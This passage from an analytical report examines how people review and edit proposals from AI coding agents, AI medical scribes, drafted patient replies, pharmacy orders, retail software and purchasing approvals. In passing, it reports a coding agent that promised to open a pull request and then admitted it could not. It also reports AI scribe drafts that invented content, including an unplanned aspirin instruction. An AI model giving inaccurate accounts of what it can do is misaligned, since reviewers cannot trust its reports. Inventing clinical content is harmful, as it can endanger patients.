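Respondents also worried about responsibility. For AI code, 29.3% gave unclear ownership as a reason to pause a review, about twice the share for human code. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026), which draws on the same survey, respondents were more willing to review an agent's pull request if someone would answer questions about it and maintain the code after it was merged. A reviewer who rewrites part of the code may end up with both tasks by default.

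### Sending code back to an agent

Zhong and colleagues found that review conversations had 11.8% more comments when a person reviewed an agent's code than when a person reviewed human code. Conversations about human code averaged 1.76 comments, so the difference is only about a fifth of a comment. The sample for agents' code was also much smaller, with 6,519 conversations compared with 116,874 for human code.

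Some of the extra discussion is wasted. In one 16-turn conversation, a reviewer asked the agent to move part of its work to a separate pull request. The agent said it would, then admitted that it couldn't create pull requests.

Another result probably makes agents look worse than they are. Only 17.5% of the conversations about agents' code ended with a related change after the first round of human comments, compared with 47.6% for human code. But Zhong and colleagues counted consecutive comments by people as one round, so a reply from an agent ended the round, while a reply from a human author continued it. About two-thirds of the conversations about agents' code went on after the first round. Of the third that stopped there, about half ended with a change, much the same as for human code. Agents did do worse in later rounds, when reviewers' comments were less likely to lead straight to a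 change.

*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* reports on interviews from July and August 2025 with 17 experienced users of coding agents, 12 of them at the researchers' own company. These developers found it tiring to send code back, because each time they asked an agent to fix something, they felt they had to review all the code again in case it had changed other parts. Correcting an agent halfway through a task often didn't work. One developer preferred to stop the agent, rewrite the instructions and start over.

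Editing the code by hand avoids another round with the agent, but it can be slow. One developer who wanted to change something as small as a font size spent "quite a bit of time" working out code that an AI had written. Unfamiliar code also makes a direct edit riskier, because the reviewer can't easily tell what else depends on the line they are changing.

Many of the developers coped by reading less. They checked the agent's plan instead of the code, relied on passing tests, or skimmed a summary of the changes. One had shipped a feature in Go, a programming language they hadn't known a month earlier, after reading every line and deciding it "looked legit". Others still read and approved every line of code that a larger system depended on, though some were more relaxed about prototypes.

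Agents sometimes depart from their plans, and code can pass its tests and still contain a fault, as in the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues. The interviews can't show how many faults these shortcuts let through, because the researchers asked people about their work and didn't test the code.

### When a reviewer approves their own edit

The reviewer who cut the purchasing order from 400 units to 250 also approved the new number. Similarly, a code reviewer can approve a pull request, push a fix (upload new commits to the branch) and merge the result before anyone else has read the fix.

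GitHub's *About protected branches* describes two optional settings that make this harder. One cancels existing approvals when the proposed changes are no longer the ones the reviewers approved. The other requires the latest push to be approved by someone other than the person who made it.

| Settings in use | After an approving reviewer pushes a fix | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | The approval stands | Nobody else reads the fix |
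| Cancel old approvals | All approvals lapse | The same reviewer can approve again |
| Require another person to approve the latest push | Someone else must approve | Other required approvals may date from before the fix |
| Both | All approvals lapse, and someone else must approve | The second person may approve without reading |

When a reviewer edits the code, requiring approval from another person matters most, because cancelling the old approval only makes the same reviewer approve the code again. GitHub recommends cancelling approvals when a team is worried that someone will slip unapproved code into an approved pull request. OpenSSF's *Default Branch Should Require New Code Changes After Approval To Be Re-Approved*, guidance from a group that works on open-source security, gives the same reason. If old approvals stay valid, an attacker could add dangerous code just before the merge,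 or an honest developer could add a bug.

Even a one-character fix can cancel an approval on GitHub, because its rules, unlike those for the second check in CHAP, don't depend on the size of the edit. Approvals can also lapse when the code underneath a pull request changes. Since GitHub's *Security enhancements to required approvals on pull requests* (2023), this happens if the point where the branch meets the main code moves and brings in new changes.

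The requirement for another person's approval has a gap, though, because it covers only the latest push. If a reviewer pushes a large fix and the author then pushes a small formatting change, the reviewer appears to be free to approve the whole pull request, including their own fix. The author had a chance to read the fix but didn't have to. If the author is an agent, the reviewer may be the only person involved.

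A suggestion handles this better when a human author applies it, because the author has to at least glance at the new lines first. A larger edit needs a second reviewer, who has to spend time on code that one person has already read and corrected. Projects short of reviewers may leave both settings off. Even when the settings are on, administrators can bypass them unless the project disallows it.

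## Records of clinical orders and of AI-drafted notes and replies

A pharmacist who thinks a prescription is wrong usually has to ask the doctor before changing the treatment, but a doctor can rewrite an AI-drafted note or reply without asking anyone. Pharmacy records show that the number of changes is a poor measure of safety, because some changes may save a life while others may only fix paperwork. Records of AI drafts show heavy editing, but they rarely show whether the final text was right.

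### How a pharmacist checks an order

In hospitals, pharmacists review doctors' medication orders, a check called order verification. The doctor's order is the proposal. *Evaluation of Pharmacy Inquiries in Physician Order Reviews for Medication Safety* (Cho, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes this process at a large teaching hospital in South Korea. The pharmacist checks whether the drug, dose, frequency and length of treatment suit the patient's illness and kidney function, and looks for interactions and duplicated drugs. If something looks wrong, the pharmacist contacts the doctor and recommends a change. The doctor accepts it fully, partly or not at all, and the pharmacist records the outcome.

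Pharmacists check drug orders at different points in different countries, according to *Closed-Loop Medication Management with an Electronic Health Record System* (Shermock, Shermock and Schepel, 2023). In US hospitals, they verify orders before nurses can take routine drugs from the dispensing cabinet, except in emergencies or when a doctor is present as the drug is given. In most of Finland, they check only certain orders, such as those for high-risk drugs, and only on weekdays. A nurse may already have given the drug before the pharmacist checks the order, so the check can correct only later doses.

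The law and local policy determine what pharmacists may change on their own. They can usually clear up clerical details, but they need the prescriber's agreement to change the drug or dose unless a standing arrangement already allows it. A change that needs the prescriber's agreement resembles a suggested change on GitHub.

Doctors' right to refuse matters because they turned down more than 10,000 changes that would have taken effect if the Korean pharmacists had been able to edit orders directly. Over 14 years, the pharmacists recorded 58,630 queries about possible problems with an order, and doctors accepted 82.4% of the recommendations. They accepted 91.1% of corrections to a dose's unit, such as changing 4.45 vials of an antibiotic to 4.45 grams (one vial), but only 63.9% of recommendations about how to give a drug, such as switching from a drip to tablets. Doctors who refused mostly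 said that the benefits outweighed the risks. Some of those refusals may have been mistakes, but Cho and colleagues have no data on what happened to the patients.

### What a modification rate counts

Obasi, Tinsley and Doyle (2015), in *Prevalence and risk factors for modified prescriptions in an Irish community pharmacy*, examined 866 prescriptions from five weeks in late 2012 and counted 155 modifications (17.9%). Of these, 147 involved prescription-only medicines. In 128 of the 147, the pharmacy only needed to clear up a clerical point before dispensing. The other 19, about 2% of all prescriptions examined, could have had clinical consequences if left unchanged. Staff settled about half of the 147 with the patient or their representative.

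A stricter rule about paperwork could therefore double this pharmacy's modification rate without making any patient safer. The number of queries also depends on how carefully pharmacists look for problems. At the Korean hospital, queries about antibiotics rose steeply after 2014, when the hospital assigned one pharmacist to monitor their use. Cho and colleagues couldn't calculate the share of all orders that led to a query.

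When community pharmacists have doubts about a prescription from a cancer hospital in Japan, they phone the hospital, where a pharmacist takes the call and consults the prescribing doctor as needed. In *Details of oral anticancer drug prescription audits by community pharmacists*, Shibutani, Ikou and colleagues (2026) reviewed 384 such queries about oral cancer drugs, of which 295 (77%) led to a change. Hospital pharmacists rated how much harm each error could have done.

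| Rating of the error | Queries | Queries that led to a change |
|---|---|---|
| Potentially lethal | 19 | 19 (100%) |
| Serious | 62 | 48 (77%) |
| Significant | 106 or 113 | 68 (60% to 64%) |
| Minor, or no error | 190 or 197 | 160 (81% to 84%) |

The audit gives two totals for the "significant" group, and the last row is what remains after subtracting the others. Shibutani and colleagues conclude that more serious queries led to changes more often, which is true of the top three rows but not the last. At least 135 of the 295 changes were to prescriptions with no error. Many queries came from patients who had pills left over or wanted a different medicine, and doctors have little reason to refuse such requests.

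The 19 potentially lethal cases included eight wrong treatment periods, six wrong doses and five drugs that the doctor had forgotten to prescribe. A simple count of modifications gives each of these errors the same weight as taking a patient's leftover pills off the next supply. The audit can't show how many errors the pharmacists missed, so it doesn't give a repair rate. It also doesn't explain why 14 serious queries led to no change. The doctor may have had a good reason for the original order, or may have left a real error in place.

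### Amazon Pharmacy's drafted directions

In Amazon's online pharmacy, a technician rewrites the doctor's directions in a standard form that patients can follow, and a pharmacist checks the result. If the pharmacist finds a mistake and sends the directions back, the pharmacy counts a near miss. A single wrong word can cause one. Methotrexate, for example, can kill a patient who takes it daily instead of weekly.

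*Large language models for preventing medication direction errors in online pharmacies* (Pais, Liu and colleagues, 2024) describes MEDIC, a system that drafts medication directions for pharmacy technicians. It first standardises the doctor's wording. A small language model then picks out parts such as the dose, route and frequency, and fixed rules assemble them into a sentence and check it against a database of medicines. The technician can adopt the draft, edit it or write something else. MEDIC also compares what the technician typed with the doctor's original and flags any differences.

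If the frequency is missing or the directions contain conflicting values, MEDIC produces no draft and the technician starts from the doctor's words. In a test on 1,200 prescriptions, another model, trained on 1.5 million past directions, always produced a draft, and its drafts contained about 1.5 times as many potential near misses as MEDIC's. On the roughly 80% of prescriptions for which MEDIC did produce a draft, however, the other model made only 0.58 times as many errors as MEDIC. MEDIC had fewer potential near misses overall because it produced no drafts for the hardest cases. Withholding these drafts also keeps the technician from anchoring on a bad one.

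Amazon then used MEDIC in the live pharmacy. Compared with the previous software, near misses involving directions fell by 33%, technicians' adoption of suggestions rose by 28.5%, and their edits to adopted suggestions fell by 44.3%.

Fewer edits could mean that the drafts were better or that technicians had stopped checking them. The fall in near misses suggests the drafts were better, but a near miss is an error that a pharmacist caught. If neater directions made pharmacists less watchful, near misses would also fall, and more errors would reach patients. Pais and colleagues don't report how many errors reached patients. They also compared periods before and after the change, so something else may have changed too. The edits ranged from major revisions to formatting, so much of the 44.3% may have had nothing to do with safety.

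The pharmacy's procedure still has an advantage over most agent software because when a technician edits a draft, a pharmacist checks the edited version before it takes effect.

### What clinicians change in AI-drafted notes

An AI scribe listens to a medical visit and drafts the note for the patient's record. The clinician edits the draft and signs it, usually with no second check. *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared drafts with final versions for 200 visits at a Californian health system. The notes came from 73 clinicians using scribes from two companies. The researchers grouped the changes into 713 edits, each covering one or more neighbouring sentences.

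| What the edit changed | Share of the 713 edits |
|---|---|
| Tests, procedures and lab orders | 40.0% |
| Symptoms | 30.3% |
| Medications | 27.3% |
| Diagnoses | 25.9% |
| Medical history | 18.9% |
| Technical or everyday terms | 7.2% |
| How certain a statement sounds | 4.1% |

One edit could fall into several groups. The sample contained only notes that clinicians had edited, so it doesn't show how often they leave a draft unedited.

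Most of these edits changed clinical content, but not all of them were corrections. Changing "Lexapro" to "escitalopram" replaces a brand name with the drug's generic name, which is a refining edit. In another note, the draft gave a diagnosis of dermatomyositis, an inflammatory disease of the skin and muscles. The clinician changed it to a suspected drug rash after a negative test, which is a substituting edit. Other edits added information that may not have been in the scribe's audio, such as a hand surgeon's measurements for individual fingers. Guo and colleagues had no recordings and didn't check whether the drafts or the edits were correct, so we can't tell from their data how many edits were corrections.

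How much clinicians edit a note also depends on who might read it later. According to *Clinicians’ rationale for editing ambient AI–drafted clinical notes* (2026), clinicians who faced more scrutiny over billing and legal liability reported putting more effort into correcting and rewriting drafts.

*Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) reports on a pilot at another Californian health system, in which 31 doctors assessed AI drafts of notes from their own visits in the summer of 2024. Of 356 drafts, 18% left out something the doctor would have included, 11.5% contained something the AI had made up, and 9.3% misreported something from the conversation. Nineteen drafts (5.3%) had an error that could have caused serious harm if left uncorrected. One included an instruction for a patient with ankle pain to start taking aspirin,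 which was not the doctor's plan.

Doctors found nothing wrong with 68% of the assessed drafts, yet they left only 14.9% unedited in a separate set of 960 notes from the same pilot, so many edits were probably additions or matters of taste. The typical note had 9% of its words changed, but the average for individual doctors ranged from 1.9% to 69.3%. Differences that large probably come more from the doctors than from the drafts. Taylor and colleagues didn't match the two sets of notes, so nobody knows whether the unedited notes were also the ones with nothing wrong.

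### Why omissions survive editing

To show the value of human review, O'Kane, Stonehouse-Smith and colleagues (2026), in *For the record*, a review of AI scribes, cite a fall in the share of notes with clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8%. The figures come from Zhou, Blackley and colleagues (2018), in *Analysis of Errors in Dictated Clinical Documents Assisted by Speech Recognition Software*, which studied dictated notes rather than notes drafted by AI scribes. In 2016, doctors dictated 217 notes and speech-recognition software typed them up. Professional transcriptionists then edited the text before the doctors reviewed and signed it. Zhou and colleagues compared each version with their own careful transcript of the recording. They counted an error as clinically significant if it could change how someone read the note and so affect the patient's care.

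| Version of the note | Notes with a clinically significant error | Total number of such errors |
|---|---|---|
| Typed by the software | 138 (63.6%) | 468 |
| Edited by a transcriptionist | 32 (14.7%) | 41 |
| Signed by the doctor | 17 (7.8%) | 21 |

The transcriptionists did most of the repairing. If no sound note picked up a new error along the way, the whole process repaired 88% of faulty notes, but the doctors repaired only 15 of the 32 that reached them, or 47%. With an AI scribe, there is usually no transcriptionist, so the doctor has to make all the repairs. Doctors might repair more than 47% of faulty raw drafts, since the transcriptionists had already removed the easy errors from the notes the doctors saw. But the 7.8% is the result of transcriptionists and doctors working together, so it isn't evidence that a doctor would do as well alone.

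Missing words were slightly harder to repair than other errors. They made up 34.7% of all errors in the software's text, 37.7% after the transcriptionists' edits and 40.5% in the signed notes. At the last step, the number of missing-word errors fell by 24% and the number of other errors by 32%.

Omissions can be hard to notice from the text alone. In one case, a doctor prescribed the opioid oxycodone every four hours "PRN for pain", meaning only as needed. The software dropped "PRN", and neither the transcriptionist nor the doctor put it back. The remaining text looks like a normal instruction to take an opioid every four hours, so a reader would have to remember what the doctor said or replay the recording to notice the gap. A wrong word can be easier to spot, as when the software turned a "groin mass" into a "grown mass", though that error also made it into a signed note.

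Memory fades quickly, and doctors signed half the notes more than 23 hours after the edited version was ready. Transcriptionists put question marks and a blank where they can't make out a word, and doctors signed 16 notes that still contained these visible marks. In three of them, the missing word was clinically significant. Lack of time or attention must therefore explain some of the surviving omissions.

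AI scribes probably make the problem worse because they summarise the conversation instead of transcribing it. A summary is meant to leave things out, so a short note doesn't look incomplete. *From Clinical Encounter to Draft Documentation* (2026) points out that a fluent note may also discourage doctors from checking it closely enough to find its errors. In the pilot that Taylor and colleagues ran, omissions were the most common fault, but those doctors were filling in a form that asked whether anything was missing, usually on the day of the visit. Doctors aren't asked this in ordinary use. A doctor could compare the draft with a transcript of the visit, but doing so for every note would use up much of the time the scribe saves.

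### Live trials of drafted replies

Some hospitals' record systems also draft replies to patients' messages. The clinician sees the draft beside the message and can start from it or from a blank reply.

Tai-Seale, Baxter and colleagues (2024), in *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians’ Electronic Communication*, tested this at a health system in San Diego in 2023. They randomly assigned 52 volunteer doctors to get the drafts immediately or three weeks later, and 70 colleagues never got them. Across 10,679 replies, access to drafts made doctors spend 21.8% more time reading before they began a reply and made the replies 17.9% longer, but it didn't significantly change the time they spent writing.

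Two of the published examples show doctors overruling the draft. In one, a patient had written about elbow pain, and the draft suggested an X-ray or physical therapy. The doctor kept the friendly opening but wrote that an X-ray was unlikely to show much and that an examination should come first. In the other, the draft offered to prescribe a higher dose of a weight-loss drug, and the doctor kept the pleasantries but questioned the dose. Both are substituting edits, and approving either draft would have meant giving medical advice the doctor didn't agree with. The system also added a sentence to replies stating that the doctor had "reviewed and edited" the automatic text, but it did so by default, so the sentence is not evidence that the doctor did either.

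Clinicians at a Dutch university hospital had to open an AI draft for review before they could send it. Bootsma-Robroeks, Workum and colleagues (2025), in *AI-generated draft replies to patient messages*, studied 919 replies that 100 clinicians sent there. The clinicians started from the draft 58% of the time, but most of those replies kept very little of it. Only 227 replies, a quarter of the total, scored at least 10% on a measure of wording shared with the draft.

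| How the clinician replied | Replies | Median time before starting | Median time writing | Median total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From a blank page | 390 | 34 seconds | 88 seconds | 157 seconds |
| From the draft, keeping very little | 302 | 54 seconds | 100 seconds | 171 seconds |
| From the draft, keeping more | 227 | 53 seconds | 74 seconds | 153 seconds |

A usable draft saved about as much writing time as it took to read. The clinicians chose how to reply, so they may have reserved the drafts for simpler messages.

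Clinicians used drafts even less in three American deployments that Hu and colleagues reviewed, at 12%, 17.5% and 20%. In the second, they used only 2.6% of drafts with little or no editing. The third showed no time savings, but its clinicians reported a lighter workload and less exhaustion.

Clinicians often reject AI-drafted replies, whereas people nearly always approve permission prompts from coding agents. A clinician knows the patient and can write a short reply in a minute or two, so rejecting a draft takes little extra time. Clinicians who reject many drafts may still miss the dangerous ones. In the simulation, each planted error went unnoticed by most doctors.

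Better drafts will probably reduce editing. In *Retrospective Comparison of Radiation Oncology Patient Message Responses*, Cao, Mastroleo and colleagues (2026) had six clinicians rate replies to 51 messages from cancer patients without knowing which system had written them. On a four-point scale of how much editing a reply needed, drafts from the record system used in both live trials averaged 2.38. Replies from two systems built on GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which are no longer new, averaged 1.46 and 1.41. The clinicians estimated the editing effort and were not timed making edits.

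## Records of purchasing, expense claims and requests granted in part

Retailers can eventually check from sales figures whether an edit helped, but hospitals usually have no similar check. Retailers' records show that people improved the software's proposals when they had information the software didn't use, and often made them worse otherwise. When a reviewer cuts a person's request, such as an expense claim or a course of treatment, the records seldom show whether the cut was right.

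### Store managers who moved orders to quieter days

Many supermarkets use software that recommends how much of each product a store should order. *Ordering Behavior in Retail Stores and Implications for Automated Replenishment* (Van Donselaar, Gaur and colleagues, 2010) examines how managers at one chain changed these recommendations. It uses data on orders, deliveries and sales for 19,417 product-store combinations from five stores.

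The managers consistently brought orders forward from busy days to quieter ones. How much they did so depended on features of the product, such as its shelf space, how unpredictable its sales were and how large a case was compared with normal demand. The results suggest the managers were improving on the software, which did not account for the cost of handling goods in the store or the extra sales from keeping shelves full.

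Van Donselaar and colleagues then built a method that learned from the managers' changes and applied them automatically. It spread the work more evenly than the managers did, with about the same amount of stock. The managers had noticed something the software missed, but a rule could correct for it more consistently than people editing one order at a time. No stores had to follow the software's original orders for comparison, so the evidence that the managers' own edits helped comes from statistical analysis.

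### Merchants who kept products the software wanted to drop

*Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power* (Kesavan and Kushwaha, 2020) reports an experiment at a car parts retailer whose software recommended dropping certain products from certain stores. The retailer's merchants, the staff who choose what to stock, could overrule the software. For each of 4,397 products, the retailer followed the software in a random 15% of the stores and the merchants in the rest.

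The merchants' overrides reduced profitability by 5.77%. They raised profits on products whose sales were still growing, but lowered them on mature and declining products. This is probably because the software has little sales history for a new product, so a merchant's knowledge of the market adds more. Once a part has sold for years, its sales record already contains most of what the merchant knows.

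Per product and store, the typical gain from overruling the software on a growing product was two to four times the typical loss from overruling it on an older one. The overall result was still negative, so the older products must have far outnumbered the growing ones. A company with these results could keep the gains and avoid most of the losses by letting merchants overrule the software only on growing products.

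Adjustments that cause a loss on average could still bring a large benefit by catching a rare disaster. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca, in *Believing in Analytics*, recall that pricing algorithms once put a textbook on sale for $23 million, and that another fault priced thousands of products at £0.01 and cost some small vendors up to £100,000. But a veto or a simple price limit would have stopped either mistake, so neither is a reason to let managers adjust every price.

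### Planners who adjusted sales forecasts

Companies that make or distribute goods often start with a computer's forecast of demand and let a planner change it. *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments* (Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues, 2009) examined more than 60,000 forecasts from four companies. At three of the companies, the planners' adjustments made forecasts more accurate on average.

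Larger adjustments tended to improve forecasts more, while small ones often made them worse. Upward adjustments were much less likely to help than downward ones and were more often in the wrong direction, which suggests that planners were too optimistic about sales.

An adjustment makes a forecast more accurate only if it is in the right direction and less than twice the size of the correction needed. Suppose the computer forecasts sales of 100 units and the company sells 120. Raising the forecast to 130 halves the error, from 20 to 10, but raising it to 150 increases the error to 30. If sales turn out to be 102, even raising the forecast to 105 increases the error, from 2 to 3.

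Large adjustments don't necessarily fail this test more often, because planners usually have a reason for them, such as a promotion missing from the software's data. Someone who changes a forecast from 100 to 103 may just feel that it looks low. Limiting the size of edits protects accuracy when reviewers have no information that the software lacks, as in the experiments by Dietvorst and colleagues, but blocks the most useful edits when they have such information. Asking planners to state what information the software lacks would probably separate good changes from bad ones better than a limit would.

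### When a changed purchase needs a new approval

In most companies, an employee who wants to buy something submits a request with a separate line for each item. Depending on the software, the approver may be able to reduce a quantity or strike out a line, or may have to return the request for the employee to change. Once approved, the request becomes a purchase order, which goes to the supplier.

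If someone changes the order after that, the company needs a rule for whether the approval still counts. Companies commonly ask for a new approval when the total rises by more than a set amount or percentage, or when the supplier changes, but they often let reductions through. The choice of rule matters a lot for the order that a reviewer cut from 400 units to 250.

| When the company requires a new approval | Would the cut to 250 units trigger it? |
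|---|---|
| The total cost rises | No, it falls from $4,800 to $3,500 |
| The price per unit rises | Yes, from $12 to $14 |
| The quantity changes by more than 10% | Yes, it falls by 37.5% |
| Anything changes | Yes |

The first rule is meant to prevent overspending, so it doesn't flag a smaller order at a worse price. The last rule requires new approval for every change, even a corrected typing error, and people who see many such requests may stop reading them.

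A percentage limit also needs a fixed starting point. Suppose the company allows increases of up to 5% without a new approval. If the software compares each change with the previous version, five increases of 5% would raise a $4,800 order by 28%, to about $6,126, without anyone having to approve them. Comparing each change with the last approved version prevents this.

### Why the person who changes a request needs a second approver

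Separation of duties is the accounting principle that no one person should control a payment from beginning to end. Typically, one employee requests a purchase, another approves it, and others confirm the delivery and pay the invoice. An employee who wants to commit fraud then needs an accomplice, and several people have a chance to catch a mistake.

Editing weakens this protection. A manager who receives a request for 250 parts, raises it to 400 and approves it has in effect approved their own request for the extra 150. GitHub addresses the same problem in software with an option to require that the latest push be approved by someone other than the person who made it.

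Cuts are less open to abuse than increases, but an approver can change more than the amount. A manager could reduce the total while replacing the supplier with a relative's company. A sensible rule would therefore require a second approval for any change to the supplier or the bank details, regardless of the price.

If an AI agent made the original request, the second approval of the edited order should come from someone who is free to refuse. Sending the order back to the agent doesn't provide that approval, because an agent that follows instructions will probably accept a change from its supervisor. The agent may still usefully notice that the smaller order has lost its discount.

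### How little is known about expense claims

Unlike a purchase request, an expense claim is usually for money the employee has already spent. If an employee claims $90 for a dinner and the company's limit is $60, the approver can grant $60, and the employee pays the other $30. The approver can also strike out one line, such as a minibar charge, and approve the rest. The software should keep both the amount claimed and the amount approved, so that the employee can see the cut and dispute it.

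Very little published evidence exists on how well approvers do this. Companies have little reason to release their expense records, and the records alone wouldn't show which decisions were correct. A $30 cut looks like a saving whether the dinner broke the rules or the approver overlooked an exception for meals with clients. To calculate a repair rate and a harm rate, someone would have to check a sample of claims against the receipts and the company's policy, including claims that the approver paid in full. Without such checks, there is no good basis for saying that approvers who can cut claims make fewer mistakes than those who can only accept or reject them.

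### Medical treatment that insurers grant in part

California's health systems publish much more about partial approval. When a doctor wants to treat someone injured at work, the employer's insurer, or a company acting for it, checks whether the treatment is necessary, a process called utilization review. A claims examiner can approve a request, but only a physician can modify or deny it (Young and Bullis, 2026, *Independent Medical Review Trends and Outcomes*).

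The reviewing physician compares the request with the state's treatment guidelines. Most modifications reduce a quantity, for example by approving a drug without the refills or allowing fewer physiotherapy visits. The reviewer may also approve renting equipment instead of buying it. Under regulations that took effect in April 2026, the reviewer must give a clear clinical explanation for modifications as well as denials.

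Nobody has complete figures for how often each answer occurs in this system. Dworsky (2026), in *Access to Care and Medical Delivery in California Workers' Compensation*, describes a RAND study that had to rely on data from two large claims administrators, small state audits, appeals and medical bills. The table therefore combines three partial records:

- DHCS's *2025 Prior Authorization Metrics for Medi-Cal* covers a different system, the state's health insurance for people on low incomes, and leaves out drugs.
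- CWCI's *Study Shows 94.1 Percent Approval Rate for California WC Treatment Services* (2019) covers workers' compensation in the first ten months after rule changes in 2018. CWCI is a research institute that insurers and employers fund.
- daisyBill (2024), a company that sells billing software to doctors and campaigns against the current review system, counted 112,495 decisions on requests from January to July 2024.

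| Record | Approved in full | Modified | Denied |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medi-Cal, 2025 | 71% | 1% | 28% |
| Workers' compensation, 2018 (CWCI) | 92.5% | 1.6% | about 6% |
| Drugs only (CWCI) | 88.1% | 2.6% | 9.2% |
| Opioids only (CWCI) | about 74% | 8.2% | 17.4% |
| Workers' compensation, 2024 (daisyBill) | 71% | under 8%, including postponed decisions | 22% |

The two sets of figures for workers' compensation differ partly because they count different things. CWCI counted treatment that doctors had already given as well as treatment they requested. daisyBill counted only requests sent through its software, and doctors' offices had recorded a decision for 42% of those. Both organisations also have a stake in the result.

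Partial approval is uncommon in every row, though it is more common for opioids, probably because the number of pills is easy to reduce. The Medi-Cal figures also show a drawback of sending requests back for more information. In 9,439 cases, or 42% of all denials, the system refused the request automatically because the doctor or clinic didn't reply. Some of those patients may have needed the treatment.

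Where reviewers approve almost everything, review may achieve little. In 2018, California stopped requiring advance review for most treatment in the first 30 days after an injury. Rennane, Heins and colleagues (2026), in *Examining the Impact of Senate Bill 1160 on Utilization Review*, found that two claims administrators had already been approving more than 90% of these early requests. After the change, the average wait for a first physiotherapy visit within those 30 days fell from 13.4 days to 11.9, and most other treatment changed little.

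### A second doctor who checks the cut

An injured worker who disagrees with a modification or denial can ask for an independent medical review. A doctor working for the state's contractor then upholds or overturns the decision. The reviewer's edit therefore gets a second check only if the worker or their lawyer asks for one.

Young and Bullis report that these doctors upheld 89.8% of the decisions they reviewed in 2025. Modifications were at issue in 11.9% of all cases and in 21.3% of cases about physiotherapy and mental health care. Young and Bullis attribute the 11.9% to six types of treatment, but their figures for those types add up to 8.9%, so 11.9% appears to be the total for all treatment.

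The 89.8% combines modifications with denials. CWCI's earlier study found that the independent doctors rarely overturned reductions in quantity or duration. But the first doctor and the independent one work from the same guidelines, so their agreement mainly shows that the first applied them correctly. It doesn't show that a patient who got six visits recovered as well as they would have with twelve.

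People also seem to contest cuts less often than refusals. In CWCI's 2018 figures, modifications made up about a fifth of decisions that went against the doctor's request, but they made up only 11.8% of independent reviews in early 2019. If both figures define modifications the same way, patients appealed them about half as often as denials. Many patients may have been satisfied with what they got, and their doctors could ask for more later if the first visits helped. But the lower appeal rate also means that a wrongly reduced treatment is less likely than a wrongly refused one to reach a second doctor.

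### How people respond when they expect a cut

A department that needs $80,000 and expects the reviewer to cut its request by 20% can ask for $100,000. It then gets the $80,000, and the records show a $20,000 saving that never happened. If it had asked for $80,000, it would have received $64,000. Accountants call such padding budgetary slack. It is a practical version of the problem in the formal models, where a buyer who foresees the manager's edits stops revealing the true need.

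Padding a request helps the requester if the reviewer cuts every request by the same percentage, but not if the reviewer cuts to a fixed limit that the unpadded request would already exceed. CHBRP's *Utilization Management* (2026) gives the example of a health plan that covers 30 pills a month even if the doctor prescribes 60. The doctor would gain nothing by prescribing 90, but a patient who needs 60 must pay for the rest or apply for an exception.

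Padding is hard to measure outside a laboratory because the reviewer doesn't know the true need. Dominguez-Martinez and Sloof could recognise distorted messages in their experiment only because they knew the facts. The Californian records don't show how many visits doctors would have requested if they hadn't expected cuts.

The records show that people don't reliably learn from reviewers' decisions how to make requests that pass. The number of independent reviews peaked at 184,735 in 2018, five years after they began, although state lawmakers had expected disputes to decline quickly as doctors learned the guidelines. The number fell to 127,215 in 2022 and rose to 152,350 in 2025. That year, 81 doctors, 1% of those involved, made 42% of the requests in dispute.

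Some doctors may have responded by requesting different treatment. After California tightened its rules on opioids, the share of disputed drug requests that were for opioids fell from 32.0% in 2018 to 18.2% in 2025, while the share for drugs applied to the skin, which include expensive painkilling creams, rose from 12.3% to 25.4%. Young and Bullis attribute much of this change to doctors looking for alternatives to opioids. A reviewer who counted only opioid disputes would miss these new requests.

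### California's limits on AI reviewers

In September 2024, California passed a law, SB 1120, on how health plans and disability insurers may use AI in these reviews. The law firm DLA Piper (2024) explains that AI may not deny, delay or modify care on the grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician or other health professional may decide whether care is necessary, and they must consider the patient's own medical records.

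The law therefore treats a machine's edit like a refusal. The separate rule for workers' compensation similarly lets a claims examiner grant a request in full but requires a physician to reduce it. This makes sense from the patient's side, because an insurer that approves six of the 12 visits a doctor requested has refused the other six.

However, SB 1120 can't guarantee that the professional thinks independently. If software recommends six visits and a physician signs the decision, the physician may have studied the case or just accepted the number.

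## Audits that count the errors reviewers add

Most records of review show what the reviewer changed but not whether the changes were right. A few audits assess this by comparing the work before and after a change or by checking the finished work against its sources. They found errors in 0.2% of the discharge orders pharmacists wrote at a London hospital, new errors in about 3% of the edits students made to a machine translation, and new bugs in 29% of a sample of software fixes. In the translation audits, people still fixed many more errors than they added.

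### Consent forms

Patients who join a medical study sign a consent form that explains the risks. In a study with many sites, the organisers write a template, and each site's ethics board can ask for changes. In 2003, William Burman and colleagues compared the forms for two tuberculosis trials before and after local boards changed them. Most of the changes only reworded the text, but the boards often introduced errors, and the local versions were harder to read.

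The National Surgical Adjuvant Breast and Bowel Project, an American group that runs cancer trials, keeps a copy of every consent form its patients sign. According to Relias Media's *QA program checks consent form accuracy*, one review found that 10% of the forms had serious anomalies that could affect patients' understanding of the trial. Where a form misstated the risks or benefits, the group had to obtain the patient's consent again. Ethics boards had asked for some of the changes to the forms, but clinic staff made others, sometimes pasting in a paragraph from an unrelated study. The group now closely reviews the forms of the first 100 patients in each new trial and warns other sites about the problems it finds.

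Translation adds another chance for the meaning to change. *Biobanking, consent, and commercialization in international genetics research* describes an international project on the genetics of type 1 diabetes that asked its sites to translate their revised forms back into English. Some forms gave permission to store only DNA, when the project also needed to store plasma and serum. The project's account doesn't include the number of forms with errors.

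### Corrections to machine translation

In *Post-editing quality* (2017), Koponen and Salmi asked five translation students to correct a Finnish machine translation of a BBC web page. The students were supposed to change only what was wrong. Koponen and Salmi then judged whether each edit was correct and whether it was necessary.

Of the 679 edits, 59 were incorrect. In 20 of these, the student tried to repair a real error and failed. In 36, the machine's version was right and the student made it wrong. The other three were a mixture.

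Koponen and Salmi also judged the words the students left unchanged, so their figures give both a repair rate and a harm rate. The students repaired 377 of 433 faulty words (87%) and introduced errors into 36 of 1,271 correct ones (2.8%), excluding 11 words with mixed edits.

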